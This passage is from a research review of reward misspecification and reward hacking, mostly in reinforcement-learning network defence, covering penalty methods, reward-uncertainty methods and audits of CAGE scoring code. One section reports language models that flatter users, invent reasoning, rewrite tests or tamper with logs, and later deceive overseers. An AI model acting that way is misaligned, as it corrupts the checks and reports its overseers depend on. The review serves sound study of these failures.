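| True reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 | Not trained |

The two penalties are identical for the language model because each answer counts as a single action. A large reward model provides the "true" reward, and a much smaller one provides the proxy.

Penalizing agents for departing from the states and actions visited by the base policy prevented reward hacking in every simulator. In traffic and glucose control, the agents also achieved about 85% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator they achieved only 11%, or 16% when Laidlaw and colleagues compared states alone, so staying close to the base policy can rule out most of the improvement even when it prevents a disaster.

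Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty weights, which a real designer cannot do. The choice strongly affects the results. In traffic, a quarter of the best weight gave a return of −54,350, almost as bad as with no penalty. In glucose control, the weight that the formula gives for a nearly uncorrelated proxy produced a return of −113,300, well below the base policy's. The theorem rules out such a result under perfect optimisation, so either the training was imperfect or the estimate of χ² was inaccurate.

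### An asset that is rarely attacked

The method has a serious weakness when used to protect an asset. If the base policy almost never faces an attack on the critical server, the correlation contains almost no information about how the proxy treats that server.

Suppose that under the base policy some ordinary machine is down on 10% of steps, with a true penalty of 1 point, and the attacker holds the server on one step in 100,000, with a penalty of 10 points. The two kinds of loss are independent. A proxy that ignores the server has a correlation of 0.994 with the true reward. A proxy that gives the agent 10 points for losing the server still has a correlation of 0.978.

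With the exact correlation, the penalty would still work. If a new policy let the attacker hold the server on 1% of steps, the true loss would be about 0.1 points per step, and the formula would subtract about the same amount for the proxy that ignores the server.

But the designer has to estimate the correlation from data, and a sample of 10,000 steps has a 90% chance of containing no loss of the server. In such a sample, either proxy matches the true reward perfectly, so the measured correlation is 1 and the formula sets the penalty weight to zero, which removes the safeguard.

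Collecting more data from the same base policy is an inefficient remedy. Starting some episodes with the intruder next to the server, or already in control of it, and checking whether the proxy falls when the true reward does would probably help more. Someone would have to judge the true reward in those states, but a few hundred well-chosen states may be more informative than a million uneventful ones.

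### Allowing for uncertainty about the reward

Recent work treats the reward itself as uncertain and trains the agent to be cautious about it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy and train the agent for the worst of them. With the proxy rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, the agent maximises

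$$r\,J(\pi,\tilde R)-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-J(\pi,\tilde R)^2}$$

This resembles ORPO's objective, but it leaves out of the penalty the minimum change in behaviour that a given gain in proxy reward requires.

Across five environments, the resulting agents had better worst-case returns than ORPO's agents, and their true returns were competitive. The worst-case result is less impressive because Liu and colleagues trained their agents for that measure. More usefully, they chose *r* without looking at the true reward, by picking the value with the best worst-case return.

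A version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features also shows which weights matter most. In the traffic experiment, the worst-case reward put most of its weight on acceleration, so a designer would know to check that term first. This version's advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature missing from training.

The worst possible reward has no lower limit in states that the base policy never visits. Liu and colleagues excluded trajectories that entered such states from their worst-case scores and separately reported how often those trajectories occurred. The owner of a rarely attacked server would care most about the excluded trajectories.

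Another approach trains several reward models and lowers the reward where they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules for doing this are limits or approximations of one formula,

$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where the average runs over the models' scores *r* and a smaller β means more caution. Suppose eight models give an action a score of 1 and two give it −1. A very large β yields the mean, 0.6, and a β near zero yields the minimum, −1. With β at 0.5 the result is about −0.23, so two dissenters out of ten are enough to make the action unattractive.

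The formula helps only if the models disagree more when their errors are larger. Ten models trained on data with no attacks on the server may agree and still be wrong. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of disagreement. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, describes an experiment in a small grid where agents could collect a reward for visiting trap squares, although the true reward penalised those visits. The paper reports that dividing each action's estimated value by a factor that grows with uncertainty cut visits to the traps by 93.6%. But one of the three simulated annotators was designed to give erratic scores at the traps, so the uncertainty marked the squares the agent had to avoid. The paper also gives two incompatible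 sets of counts for the same grid, with visits falling from 4,290 to 274 in one set and from 141 to 10 in the other.

Singha's rule would backfire in a task where rewards are mostly penalties, such as CAGE 2, because dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero. An action worth −10 with enough uncertainty to halve it would score −5 and beat a well-understood action worth −6. A designer would have to subtract a penalty for uncertainty instead, or shift all values above zero first.

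Evidence from language models is mixed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that pessimism improves on choosing the highest-scoring of several answers. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training, which keeps a reasoning model close to a reference policy, worsened reward hacking when training later continued online. Keeping a model close to a reference policy in one phase of training may therefore not protect against reward hacking in the next.

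### Reward hacking in large language models

Language models are now the main setting for research on reward hacking. Their developers train them on scores from models of human preference, from other AI systems or from automatic checks such as software tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys how models exploit all three. Some pad their answers, flatter the user or invent reasoning to support a guess, and some that work as agents rewrite the tests or tamper with logs. The survey also describes evidence that a model that learns such shortcuts can go on to deceive its overseers in other tasks, and that this behaviour can survive later safety training. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the model learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. If they are right, a flawed reward for a language model that defends a network could do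 harm well beyond the asset whose value the reward gets wrong.

### Designed faults and honest mistakes

These experiments show that a plausible proxy reward can produce terrible behaviour, and that the behaviour can get worse when the agent is more capable. They also allow a fair test of remedies, because the experimenter knows the correct reward.

These experiments cannot show how often designers misspecify rewards by accident. Pan and colleagues found that five of their nine proxy rewards led to harmful behavior, but this is not a failure rate, because they chose all nine to be wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted their training settings partly to make sure that the agent would hack the reward when no penalty was applied. That is sensible when testing a remedy, but it makes hacking look more common than it may be in practice. A designer trying to get the reward right would also watch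 the agent and revise the reward. Anyone who replayed the traffic simulation would notice a car parked on the ramp, although a quiet intruder on a server is much easier to miss.

Researchers also choose the true reward in these experiments. In Pan and colleagues' diabetes task, the true reward is the cost of treatment and the proxy is the patient's health risk. Their larger networks count as misaligned because the extra insulin they used to reduce the risk of dangerously low blood sugar cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same simulator with the roles reversed, so that health is the goal and cost is the flawed proxy. A network owner and a security team could likewise disagree about whether uptime or secrecy is the real objective.

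Pan and colleagues' study contains one flaw that the researchers did not plan. In Riverraid, they rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, expecting this to conflict with the game's score. Larger networks instead flew better, survived longer and scored more points, so the planned misspecification did no harm. But some agents exploited a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, which earned them a high proxy reward.

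## Experiments comparing reward functions for network defence

Researchers can't compare agents trained on different reward functions by their returns, because the returns are in different units, so they need a measure that is independent of all the rewards. Bates and colleagues proposed one for network defence in 2025 and used it in 2026 to compare five reward functions, in experiments that took about 1,478 processor-days.

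### The ground truth score

A simulator normally computes the reward once per step, after both sides have moved. If red captures a node and blue restores it within the same step, the reward is the same as if nothing had happened. A defender that loses a node on every step can therefore earn as much as one that never loses any.

The ground truth score also checks the network between the two moves:

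$$\text{Score}_t = \max\big(m_t^{\text{intra}},\, m_t^{\text{end}}\big)$$

Here *m* is the number of compromised nodes, counted in the middle of step *t* and again at its end. If red raises the number from 2 to 3 and blue brings it back to 2, the score is 3. Lower scores are better, and the results below are averages per step. The score uses information available only in a simulator, so it can be used to test an agent but not to monitor a live network.

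The five rewards were:

| Reward | Yawning Titan | CAGE 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-point | +1 if red holds no nodes | +1 if no nodes are compromised and red is still in the user subnet |
| Total-loss | −1 if red holds every node | −1 if red disrupts the operational server |
| Two-sided | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Per-node | −1 for each node red holds | Not tested |
| Full dense | Per-node, plus penalties for restoring, placing decoys and doing nothing | The competition's default reward |

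In Yawning Titan, Bates and colleagues used networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 nodes, with and without decoys. They also varied whether red always moved first in each step, blue always moved first, or the two took turns moving first, which meant that each side sometimes acted twice in a row. For every combination, they trained 25 agents with PPO and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

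Risk was measured as the average score in the worst 5% of test episodes, a form of CVaR. Two other measures assessed how reliable training was. The first is how much an agent's return fluctuates during training, after removing the trend. The second is how much the 25 runs differ over the last fifth of training, measured by the interquartile range of their standardised returns.

Both reliability measures have a problem. The first depends on the units of the reward. A per-node penalty can reach 50 points per step, whereas the one-point reward never exceeds 1, so part of the difference in stability may only be a difference in scale, unless the researchers rescaled the training curves. The second divides by a standard deviation, which removes the spread the measure is supposed to detect if that standard deviation comes from the same 25 runs.

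### Results in Yawning Titan

The two rewards that pay for a clean network did best. These are the averages over all network sizes and turn orders, with decoys available:

| Reward | Compromised nodes | Worst 5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| One-point | 2.69 | 2.87 |
| Full dense | 6.21 | 6.52 |
| Per-node | 6.29 | 6.60 |
| Total-loss | 10.29 | 10.90 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the top two overlap, so their order is uncertain, but both are clearly ahead of the dense rewards.

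Most of the difference comes from the larger networks. On two nodes, the one-point agents lost 0.60 nodes on average and the per-node agents lost 0.98. On 50 nodes, the averages were 9.75 and 17.78. The published breakdown by size contains at least one error, since it lists 8.73 compromised nodes for the full dense reward on a five-node network. The overall average implies the correct figure is about 1.65.

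Turn order matters as much as the reward. On the 50-node network with decoys, the average numbers of compromised nodes were:

| Reward | Red first | Blue first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-point | 0.90 | 1.36 | 26.98 |
| Two-sided | 0.90 | 0.81 | 18.04 |
| Full dense | 10.05 | 6.71 | 31.44 |
| Per-node | 12.53 | 8.42 | 32.39 |
| Total-loss | 22.84 | 24.33 | 33.10 |

When red moves first, the best possible score is 0.90, because red attacks on 90% of steps and blue can only clean up afterwards. All 25 one-point agents achieved this score. When blue moves first and has decoys, it can block every attack and score zero, and 23 of the 25 one-point agents did so. The average across all 25 was 1.36, which means that the other two lost about 17 nodes each, so the average is not typical of either group.

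The alternating order is harder because red can take two nodes before blue can respond. Suppose blue has no decoys and restores a captured node whenever there is one. The score averages 1.8 on steps when red moves first, since red may already hold a node from the previous step, and 0.9 on the other steps. The overall average is 1.35, close to the 1.34 scored by the best agents without decoys. Even this defender ends only about one step in seven with a clean network, so the one-point reward is rare in this harder setting.

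In the first experiments, in 2025, Bates and colleagues had already found a case where rare rewards hurt performance. They tested the one-point, total-loss and per-node rewards with the two fixed turn orders. When blue moved first and had no decoys, the network was clean on at most about one step in ten. The one-point reward still did best on two and five nodes, but the per-node reward did better than it on larger networks. On 50 nodes, the one-point agents lost 12.68 nodes and the per-node agents lost 8.30. The 2026 paper contains the same results with the sign reversed, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

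The 2026 paper reports a score of 14.31 for the two-sided reward in this setting, but its averages by network size imply about 1.4. If the lower figure is right, adding a penalty for total loss was enough to make up for how rarely the reward is given. If the higher figure is right, both dense rewards did better than either sparse reward given for a clean network.

Bates and colleagues repeated the main experiments with DQN, a learning algorithm that estimates the value of each action. The two-sided and one-point rewards again did best on average, with 1.12 and 1.48 compromised nodes, compared with 3.80 for the per-node reward. But when blue moved first, agents trained on the per-node reward lost 0.77 nodes, fewer than agents trained on any other reward. The advantage of sparse rewards is therefore large but does not hold in every configuration.

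Some of the successful policies would be unwelcome on a real network. When red moved first, the one-point agents restored a node on all 100 steps of every episode and never scanned the network or placed a decoy. This earned a perfect return, but in a company it would mean constantly wiping machines, including on the 10% of steps when nobody had attacked.

When blue moved first, the one-point agents placed decoys on more than 99% of steps and hardly ever restored anything. The same reward produced either a disruptive defence or a fairly gentle one, depending on the order of moves.

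### Why the other rewards did worse

The total-loss reward is poorly suited to this task. When the attacking red agent moved first and decoys were available, agents trained with this reward earned an average return of 0.0, the highest possible, even though red held an average of 9.31 nodes across the network sizes.

On a 50-node network, a defender that restores a node every second step limits red to a net gain of about 0.4 nodes per step. After 100 steps red holds about 40 nodes, but the defender has never received a penalty. A better defence would earn no more, so the agent has no reward signal for improving.

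The dense rewards failed for a different reason. When red moves first, the agents trained on them scored lower on those rewards than the one-point agents would. The one-point agents leave the network clean at the end of every step, so they would earn zero, the maximum, under the per-node reward. Agents trained on that reward averaged −493. The full dense reward deducts half a point per restoration, so the one-point agents would score −50 per episode under it, while the agents trained on it averaged −658.

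In these experiments, both dense rewards therefore rank the better defence higher by a wide margin, but training failed to find it. This weakens the claim that the agents learned worse defences because dense rewards encoded the wrong trade-offs.

The sign of the rewards does not explain the gap, although the successful rewards are positive and the unsuccessful ones negative. Bates and colleagues tested this on the 10-node network by subtracting 1 from the one-point reward, so that an agent received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. With fixed turn orders, the results matched or exceeded those of the original reward. They also changed the per-node penalty into a point for each clean node, and the results stayed close to those of the penalty. With red first and no decoys, for example, the scores were 1.49 for the positive version, 1.57 for the negative one and 0.90 for the one-point reward.

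They then tried adding several different constants to the one-point reward. In episodes of fixed length, this adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it cannot change which policy is best. But at first it had a large effect on training. PPO trains a policy together with an estimate of future returns, and the standard implementation caps the combined size of their updates. If the estimate is far from the true value, correcting it takes up most of the allowed update, and the policy hardly changes. Estimates start near zero, so agents learn slowly when rewards lead to large positive or negative returns.

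Bates and colleagues gave the policy and the estimate separate networks and caps, and retuned some settings. Without decoys, agents trained with nearly every version of the reward then reached the best known score. With decoys and alternating turns, agents trained with the most negative version still lost 4.98 nodes, compared with 2.69 for the unshifted reward. Oddly, a shift of 1 had not caused this harm in the sign experiment, which used the standard implementation.

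This mechanism could account for much of the trouble with dense rewards. If red holds 25 of 50 nodes, the per-node reward is −25 per step, or a long-run value of about −2,500 at γ = 0.99, whereas the worst value in the shift experiments was −18.75. The published experiments do not include dense rewards trained with separate caps.

The experiments cannot separate the effect of a reward's density from the effect of its size. Dividing the per-node penalty by the number of nodes would be a simple test, because it would bring the returns into the same range as those of the one-point reward without changing the ranking of policies.

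### Starting from a clean network

The one-point reward benefits from clean or nearly clean starts, which is one reason Bates and colleagues do not claim that sparse rewards are better in general. Defenders of real networks may not get such a start, because owners often discover an intruder only after it has spread. Suppose red already holds 25 of 50 nodes and blue has no decoys. If blue restores one node per step while red takes 0.9, blue recovers a net total of about 10 nodes in 100 steps. The network is never clean, so the one-point reward is zero whether blue recovers those nodes or gives up. The per-node reward would favour the recovery. A designer could keep the sparse reward and make episodes longer, or start some of them with only one or two captured nodes. However, an agent trained only from clean starts has no practice at winning back a network it has mostly lost.

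### Protecting the operational server in CAGE 2

CAGE 2 is a better test than the Yawning Titan networks for a designer who has a critical asset to protect. Bates and colleagues trained agents on CAGE 2 against the attacker that takes the shortest route to the operational server. They used MiniCAGE, a much faster rewrite of the simulator that also fixes some defects in the original.

By the ground truth score, the one-point reward came first with 1.29 compromised nodes, followed by the two-sided reward with 1.35, the default reward with 1.41 and the disruption-only penalty with 2.77. The confidence intervals for the first three overlap. Bates and colleagues argue that the one-point agents are also better aligned with the aims of network security, and support this with counts of what happened in an average episode:

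| Per episode of 100 turns | One-point | Default reward |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Privileged intrusions on the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Privileged intrusions on enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Privileged intrusions on user hosts | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Restorations | 66.33 | 85.58 |

The one-point agents kept red among the user machines. The default agents often let it reach the servers but nearly always removed it before it could do damage, restoring enterprise hosts 57 times per episode and the operational server 12 times. The one-point agents look far better for an owner who worries mainly about stolen data, but worse for a factory that must keep running, because they allowed about nine times as many disruptions. They also had more compromised nodes in their worst 5% of episodes, 3.11 against 2.02 for the default agents.

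The ground truth score cannot settle this, because it counts the operational server as one node among thirteen. The score is independent of the training reward, but it does not reflect the factory owner's priorities.

The default reward does give the server priority, so one way to compare the agents is to apply its penalties to these counts. For the one-point agents this gives

$$-(10 \times 0.28) - 0.33 - 1.31 - (0.1 \times 20.64) - 66.33 \approx -73$$

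and the same sum for the default agents is about −116. On this estimate, agents that never saw the default reward did better on it than agents trained on it, which would be a clear sign that training had failed.

But Bates and colleagues also scored the agents directly under the default reward, and got a different answer. Their figures, multiplied by 100 to cover a whole episode, are:

| Trained on | Mean | Median | Estimate from counts |
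|---|---|---|---|
| Default reward | −99 | −109 | −116 |
| Two-sided | −101 | −96 | −110 |
| One-point | −137 | −97 | −73 |
| Disruption-only | −225 | −204 | −92 |

The direct scores are better evidence than the estimates. The default agents have a much better mean score than the one-point agents but a slightly worse median, so the one-point agents usually do a little better and occasionally do much worse. Bates and colleagues attribute the bad cases to disruptions of the server. An owner who cares about rare failures would choose the default agents, or perhaps the two-sided ones, which had almost the same mean.

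Turn order may explain part of the discrepancy. Red moves first in CAGE 2, so if it captures a server and blue restores it in the same turn, the intrusion may be counted but not penalised. The estimate for the default agents would then be too harsh. Turn order cannot explain why the one-point agents scored 64 points worse than their estimate. At 10 points each, a gap that size would take about six more disruptions per episode, but the table of counts lists only 0.28. Either captured servers stayed captured for much longer than the counts suggest, or the two tables describe different sets of agents, in which case the counts are weak evidence about what the one-point reward usually produces.

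The disruption-only penalty is the most directly linked to the critical asset, since it penalises only disruption of the operational server. Yet agents trained with it allowed 4.93 disruptions per episode, more than any other agents. Agents trained with the one-point reward allowed 0.28 disruptions per episode, compared with 2.56 when this penalty was added. The penalty did not protect the server because the agents did not learn how to avoid being penalised.

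Comparisons with other agents suggest that Bates and colleagues' agents optimised the default reward poorly as well. Their agents scored −99 after 2.5 million training steps. In *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026), ordinary PPO agents trained on the default reward scored −21.5 against the same attacker after 300,000 steps. An agent from 2023, described below, scored −16.0.

An agent that scores −16 can restore at most 16 machines per episode on average, because each restoration deducts a point. The default agents restored 86 and the one-point agents restored 66. The finding that sparse rewards lead to more sparing use of restoration therefore comes from comparing two groups that both restored a machine on most turns.

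The simulators are not identical, but this is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) ran six pairings of scripted attackers and defenders for 500 episodes each in both MiniCAGE and the original, and the total rewards had a correlation of 1.00. The training settings differed more. Bates and colleagues used the default settings of a standard software library without tuning them, while Martinez and colleagues normalised the training data and encouraged exploration. The CAGE 2 results are therefore good evidence of which reward works best with untuned training, but not of which would protect the server best once an agent had learned to maximise it.

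In *Causally aware reinforcement learning agents for autonomous cyber defence* (2024), Purves, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues added causal structure to the reward model and compared two variants of the reward. Purves and colleagues did not examine worst-case risk, training reliability, turn order or larger networks, according to Bates and colleagues. A direct comparison of reward functions in Yawning Titan, using a network with one especially valuable node, would be useful.

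### Changing the size of the penalties

An earlier study had kept the default CAGE 2 reward as the yardstick and changed only what agents saw in training. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, started from the winning agent of the competition, which combined PPO with a fixed rule for choosing decoys. For each variant they trained 15 agents for 75,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000. The table gives average scores over 100 turns under the default reward:

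| Reward in training | Shortest-route attacker | Subnet-by-subnet attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Default | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| All except the smallest multiplied by 10 | −15.7 | −42.2 |
| Default, with +0.1 instead of 0 | −15.5 | −17.0 |
| Default, with +1 instead of 0 | −15.8 | −17.2 |
| Default, with a curiosity bonus | −18.1 | −19.0 |

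Dividing every penalty by 10 changes neither the best policy nor the relative weights of the losses, but it made the score more than twice as bad against the subnet-by-subnet attacker. Bates and colleagues suggest that very small penalties give the agent too weak a signal. This result is the clearest evidence in network defence that changing only the scale of the rewards can badly harm training, and it supports the suspicion that scale affected the dense rewards in Yawning Titan.

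The fourth variant led to almost the same score, but this variant changed the reward itself. It kept the penalty for a captured user host at 0.1 per turn and raised the penalty for a restoration from 1 to 10. Leaving aside the risk that red spreads, restoring a user host now lowers the total penalty only after more than 100 turns, which is longer than the episode, so the reward gives an agent a strong incentive to abandon the user machines.

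The scores are consistent with that interpretation. Between turns 50 and 100, agents trained on either variant lost just over half a point per turn under the default reward, and four captured user hosts would account for 0.4 points of that loss. If both groups did abandon the user machines, one did so because training failed and the other because the reward encouraged it. A designer could not tell from the scores alone which problem to fix.

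Neither problem appeared in tests against the shortest-route attacker. This attacker spends little time among the user machines, so neglecting them does the defender little harm. A designer who tested only against this attacker would have rated the fourth variant slightly better than the default.

Replacing zero rewards with small positive ones had little effect on scores, although it changes the relative penalties considerably. With a reward of 1 for every penalty-free turn, a captured user host reduces blue's reward by 1.1 points per turn if nothing else is wrong, and restoring it reduces the reward by 2. Restoration is then worthwhile after two turns instead of more than ten. The small effect on scores suggests these agents were already removing intruders early. Bates and colleagues also found no sign that agents gamed the bonus by avoiding scans that might reveal an attacker.

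The curiosity bonus rewards an agent for reaching situations whose outcome it predicts badly, which encourages exploration. It had helped earlier CAGE agents, but here it lowered the scores and made them more variable. Bates and colleagues think the baseline agent had already found most of the useful strategies, partly because the decoy rule reduced how much it needed to explore.

### Rewards written with language models

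Setting reward values by hand is tedious, and some researchers have asked language models to do it. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a description of a network simulator and a reward table written by experts. They asked it for versions of the table suited to a more proactive defender and to aggressive or stealthy attackers.

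The simulated network had 15 hosts, and blue could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The three reward tables for blue's actions were:

| Action | Experts' table | Proactive 1 | Proactive 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −5, then −1 per turn | −5, then −1 per turn |
| Place a decoy | −20 | +20, then +2 per turn | −5, then −0.5 per turn |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10, then −2 per turn | −10 |

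The first proactive table rewards activity instead of protection. A decoy placed on the first turn of a 100-turn episode earns about 220 points. Blue loses 50 points under the experts' penalties when red carries out a successful Impact on a real host. One early decoy therefore more than offsets four such attacks, even if it never stops an intruder. Mukherjee and colleagues asked for the second version so that decoys would again carry a penalty.

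They trained a defender for each combination of the three blue tables and three tables of red actions, then ran 50 test episodes for each. Their main measure is the number of turns that pass before red's first Impact in at least 95% of episodes:

| Red's table | Experts' blue table | Proactive 1 | Proactive 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

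The attacker followed the same script in all three rows, and only the penalties for its actions changed. The experiment therefore compares nine reward functions against one attacker. The stealthy table combined with Proactive 2 did best.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a defender should switch between policies according to the attacker it faces. The results don't support this, because the experiment includes only one kind of attacker. Each figure also depends on the two or three worst episodes out of 50, so differences of a few turns may be noise. The measure has some merit for protecting an asset, since it captures how soon serious damage occurs. But it leaves out everything after the first Impact, and none of the reward tables gives one host more value than another.

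Much stronger language models are now available, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model would write such a table. The first proactive table illustrates a risk that might remain even with a better model. The model was asked how to make the defender "more proactive", not how to make the server safer, and it produced numbers that made the defender more proactive.

Martinez and colleagues gave a language model a much smaller role. Their agents train on the default CAGE reward. Whenever the intruder reaches a new host, the program records the situation, and at intervals it sends some of these records to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The model recommends whether to analyse, clean or restore each host. An agent receives a bonus of at most 0.01 if its choice matches the recommendation or a related action. The agents do not use the language model after training.

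Against the shortest-route attacker in CAGE 2, agents with this advice scored −61.3 after 100,000 training steps, compared with −89.7 for ordinary PPO. After 300,000 steps, the scores were −17.9 and −21.5. Against the subnet-by-subnet attacker, the final scores were −28.6 and −30.4. The advice thus mainly speeds up learning. The final differences are small for tests of only 20 episodes.

The language model may not account for all of the improvement, because the bonus scheme also has a built-in rule that favours restoring any newly captured host missing from the model's latest advice. The paper does not compare the full method with that rule alone, which would take less compute and be easier to inspect.

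Keeping the bonus small is a sensible safeguard against bad advice. If the bonus is in the same units as the simulator's penalties, it adds at most 1 point over 100 turns, the same as the penalty for one restoration. Bad advice could slow training, but it could hardly make losing the server more rewarding than protecting it.

Martinez and colleagues also tested potential-based shaping, which had a theoretical guarantee but had rarely been tested in network defence. Bates and colleagues had left open whether it could work when the defender sees only part of the network. Martinez and colleagues used a potential that was higher when the defender's observations indicated fewer and less serious intrusions. The intermediate terms cancel whether the potential is computed from observations or from the true state, so partial observability alone does not break the guarantee.

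The shaping did not help much in practice. In CAGE 2, the best of three shaped versions ended slightly worse than PPO without shaping against both attackers, scoring −24.7 against the shortest-route attacker and −34.2 against the subnet-by-subnet attacker. In the earlier CAGE 1 task, shaping improved the final score against the subnet-by-subnet attacker from −27.7 to −18.0. The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged is of limited use while training still falls well short of that policy.

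## Audits of defence simulators, scores and trained agents

A simulator may not deduct the penalties given in its published reward function. Researchers can check by reading the code, or by staging an event and looking at the score. They have done this for CAGE 2 and CAGE 4, and both simulators differed from their documentation. Other researchers have examined trained defenders to see what they respond to and which of their actions achieve anything.

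A misleading score can come from three faults, each with its own check:

| Fault | What went wrong | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The designer wrote down priorities that the owner does not share | Ask the owner to judge some outcomes |
| Implementation | The code does not compute the reward that the designer wrote | Stage an event and compare the deduction with the rule |
| Reading | Someone takes the total as evidence of something it does not measure | Split the total into its parts and repeat the run |

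Faults in the simulator, the score or the trained agent can produce the same symptoms. A defender may score well but lose an asset it should have protected, or score poorly despite protecting it well.

### Missing penalties in CAGE 2

Emerson and colleagues found several bugs in the CAGE 2 code. The simulator treated one type of decoy as another, and some intrusions never appeared in the blue agent's observations. Only certain exploits reliably triggered the reward penalty for a captured host.

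A missing penalty changes what blue should do. Under the documented rule, ignoring discounting and the risk that red spreads, restoring a captured user host is worthwhile if more than 10 turns remain. If the penalty registered for only half of all captures, and blue could not tell which half, the average benefit of restoring a host would halve and the threshold would rise to 20 turns. With this bug, blue could also score a perfect 0 even though red got in by a route that carried no penalty.

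Emerson and colleagues don't report how often penalties went missing, so it is unclear how inaccurate older CAGE 2 scores are. They released a corrected version of the original simulator alongside MiniCAGE. A developer guide in the Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus* repository describes one of the fixes, to the Remove action, which used to report success whether or not it had evicted the intruder.

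According to the guide, Remove also fails whenever red broke in through a service that runs under an administrator account. The guide lists only one service on each of the four operational machines, including the critical server, and it runs under such an account. Blue's only remedy there is Restore, which carries a 1-point penalty each time. The guide notes that this behaviour may be intended, but an agent's designer would need to know about it.

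Once red uses Impact, the code deducts 10 points every turn until blue restores the operational server, whereas the published reward formula appears to deduct them only on turns when red uses Impact. A single disruption with 80 turns left can therefore lead to a deduction of 800 points. The continuing deduction is arguably closer to what a factory owner would want, since a broken service stays broken until someone repairs it.

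The guide also contradicts Foley and colleagues, who wrote that red can reach the operational server only through the operational hosts. The attacker that takes the shortest route goes straight from an enterprise server to the operational server. Against this attacker, the low penalty for losing an operational host matters less than the documentation suggests, because the route runs through an enterprise server, whose loss carries ten times the penalty.

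### An undocumented charge in CAGE 4

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) is the most thorough audit so far. It examines the CAGE 4 simulator and the two defenders that other researchers usually compare theirs with. These are KEEP, the graph-based defender by King and colleagues, and H-MARL Expert, in which a top-level policy chooses among specialised ones. KEEP came fifth of 14 in the competition, and none of the four teams above it released any code. The released version of H-MARL Expert appeared after the competition.

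Rice and colleagues reproduced both published scores to within about 2.5 points. They then ran the defenders on the same 100 episodes and recorded the rewards and the actions that the simulator carried out. For KEEP, they also recorded which hosts the red agent actually held.

The reward tables that TTCP published contain no penalty for restoring a machine. The code deducts 1 point for every Restore anyway. Against the competition's standard attacker, this has a large effect on the scores:

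| Average per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −187.32 | −136.43 | 50.89 |
| Restores ordered, at 1 point each | 77.46 | 37.20 | 40.26 |
| Charge as a share of the loss | 41.4% | 27.3% | |
| Score without the charge | −109.86 | −99.23 | 10.63 |

About four fifths of the difference between the two scores is the penalty for restoring. The remaining 10.6 points are less than the 14.9-point difference between two runs of KEEP on the same episodes. H-MARL Expert's higher score is therefore not good evidence that it protects the base far better.

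Removing the penalty for restoring from the scores afterwards does not show how the defenders would perform without it. If TTCP dropped the penalty and both teams retrained, their agents would probably restore more often, and the ranking might change again.

The one-point penalty for restoring a host may not be a mistake in itself. A comment in the code describes it as a flat penalty for the host's downtime, and wiping a machine does take someone's time. But the documented tables already penalise downtime through the user's lost work, by up to 5 points in an ordinary zone and up to 50 in the operational zone of an active mission. The extra point adds 20% to the smaller figure and 2% to the larger one, so it discourages restoring mostly in the zones that matter least to the mission.

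How much the penalty for restorations distorts a score depends on the attacker. Rice and colleagues wrote a second attacker that gains full control faster and spends more of its time disrupting hosts. Against it, KEEP scored −1,115.65 and H-MARL Expert scored −842.76, and the penalty's share of the loss fell to 6.6% and 4.9% respectively. Scores against this attacker therefore mostly measure harm to the base, while scores against the standard attacker measure harm and the number of restorations in comparable amounts.

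A user had already reported in 2024 that Restore was the only blue action with a penalty. The maintainers replied that they would probably leave the code alone, because changing it would make agents impossible to compare, and would update the documentation instead. When Rice and colleagues checked a version from October 2025, the tables still did not list the penalty.

### Penalties for actions that never happened

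Many actions in CAGE 4 take several steps. According to TTCP's documentation, agents should wait until one action ends before starting another. If an agent submits an action too early, the simulator discards it without an error message, but still deducts one point if the action was a Restore.

An agent that uses the documented observations cannot see whether it is busy, so it has to track how long its actions take. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid this problem because their programmers found the busy signal elsewhere in the simulator and made the agents wait while it shows they are busy.

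Rice and colleagues switched this check off in H-MARL Expert. The agents then sent an average of 146 Restores per episode while busy, and the simulator discarded all of them. In all 100 episodes, the simulator carried out the same actions as before, and the same events happened to the same machines and users, but the score fell from −136.43 to −282.41. The ground truth score of Bates and colleagues, which ignores the reward, would have been identical for both runs.

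KEEP lost 99.58 points in the same test, again almost entirely because of the charge. Without their checks, the two defenders would be only 4.49 points apart.

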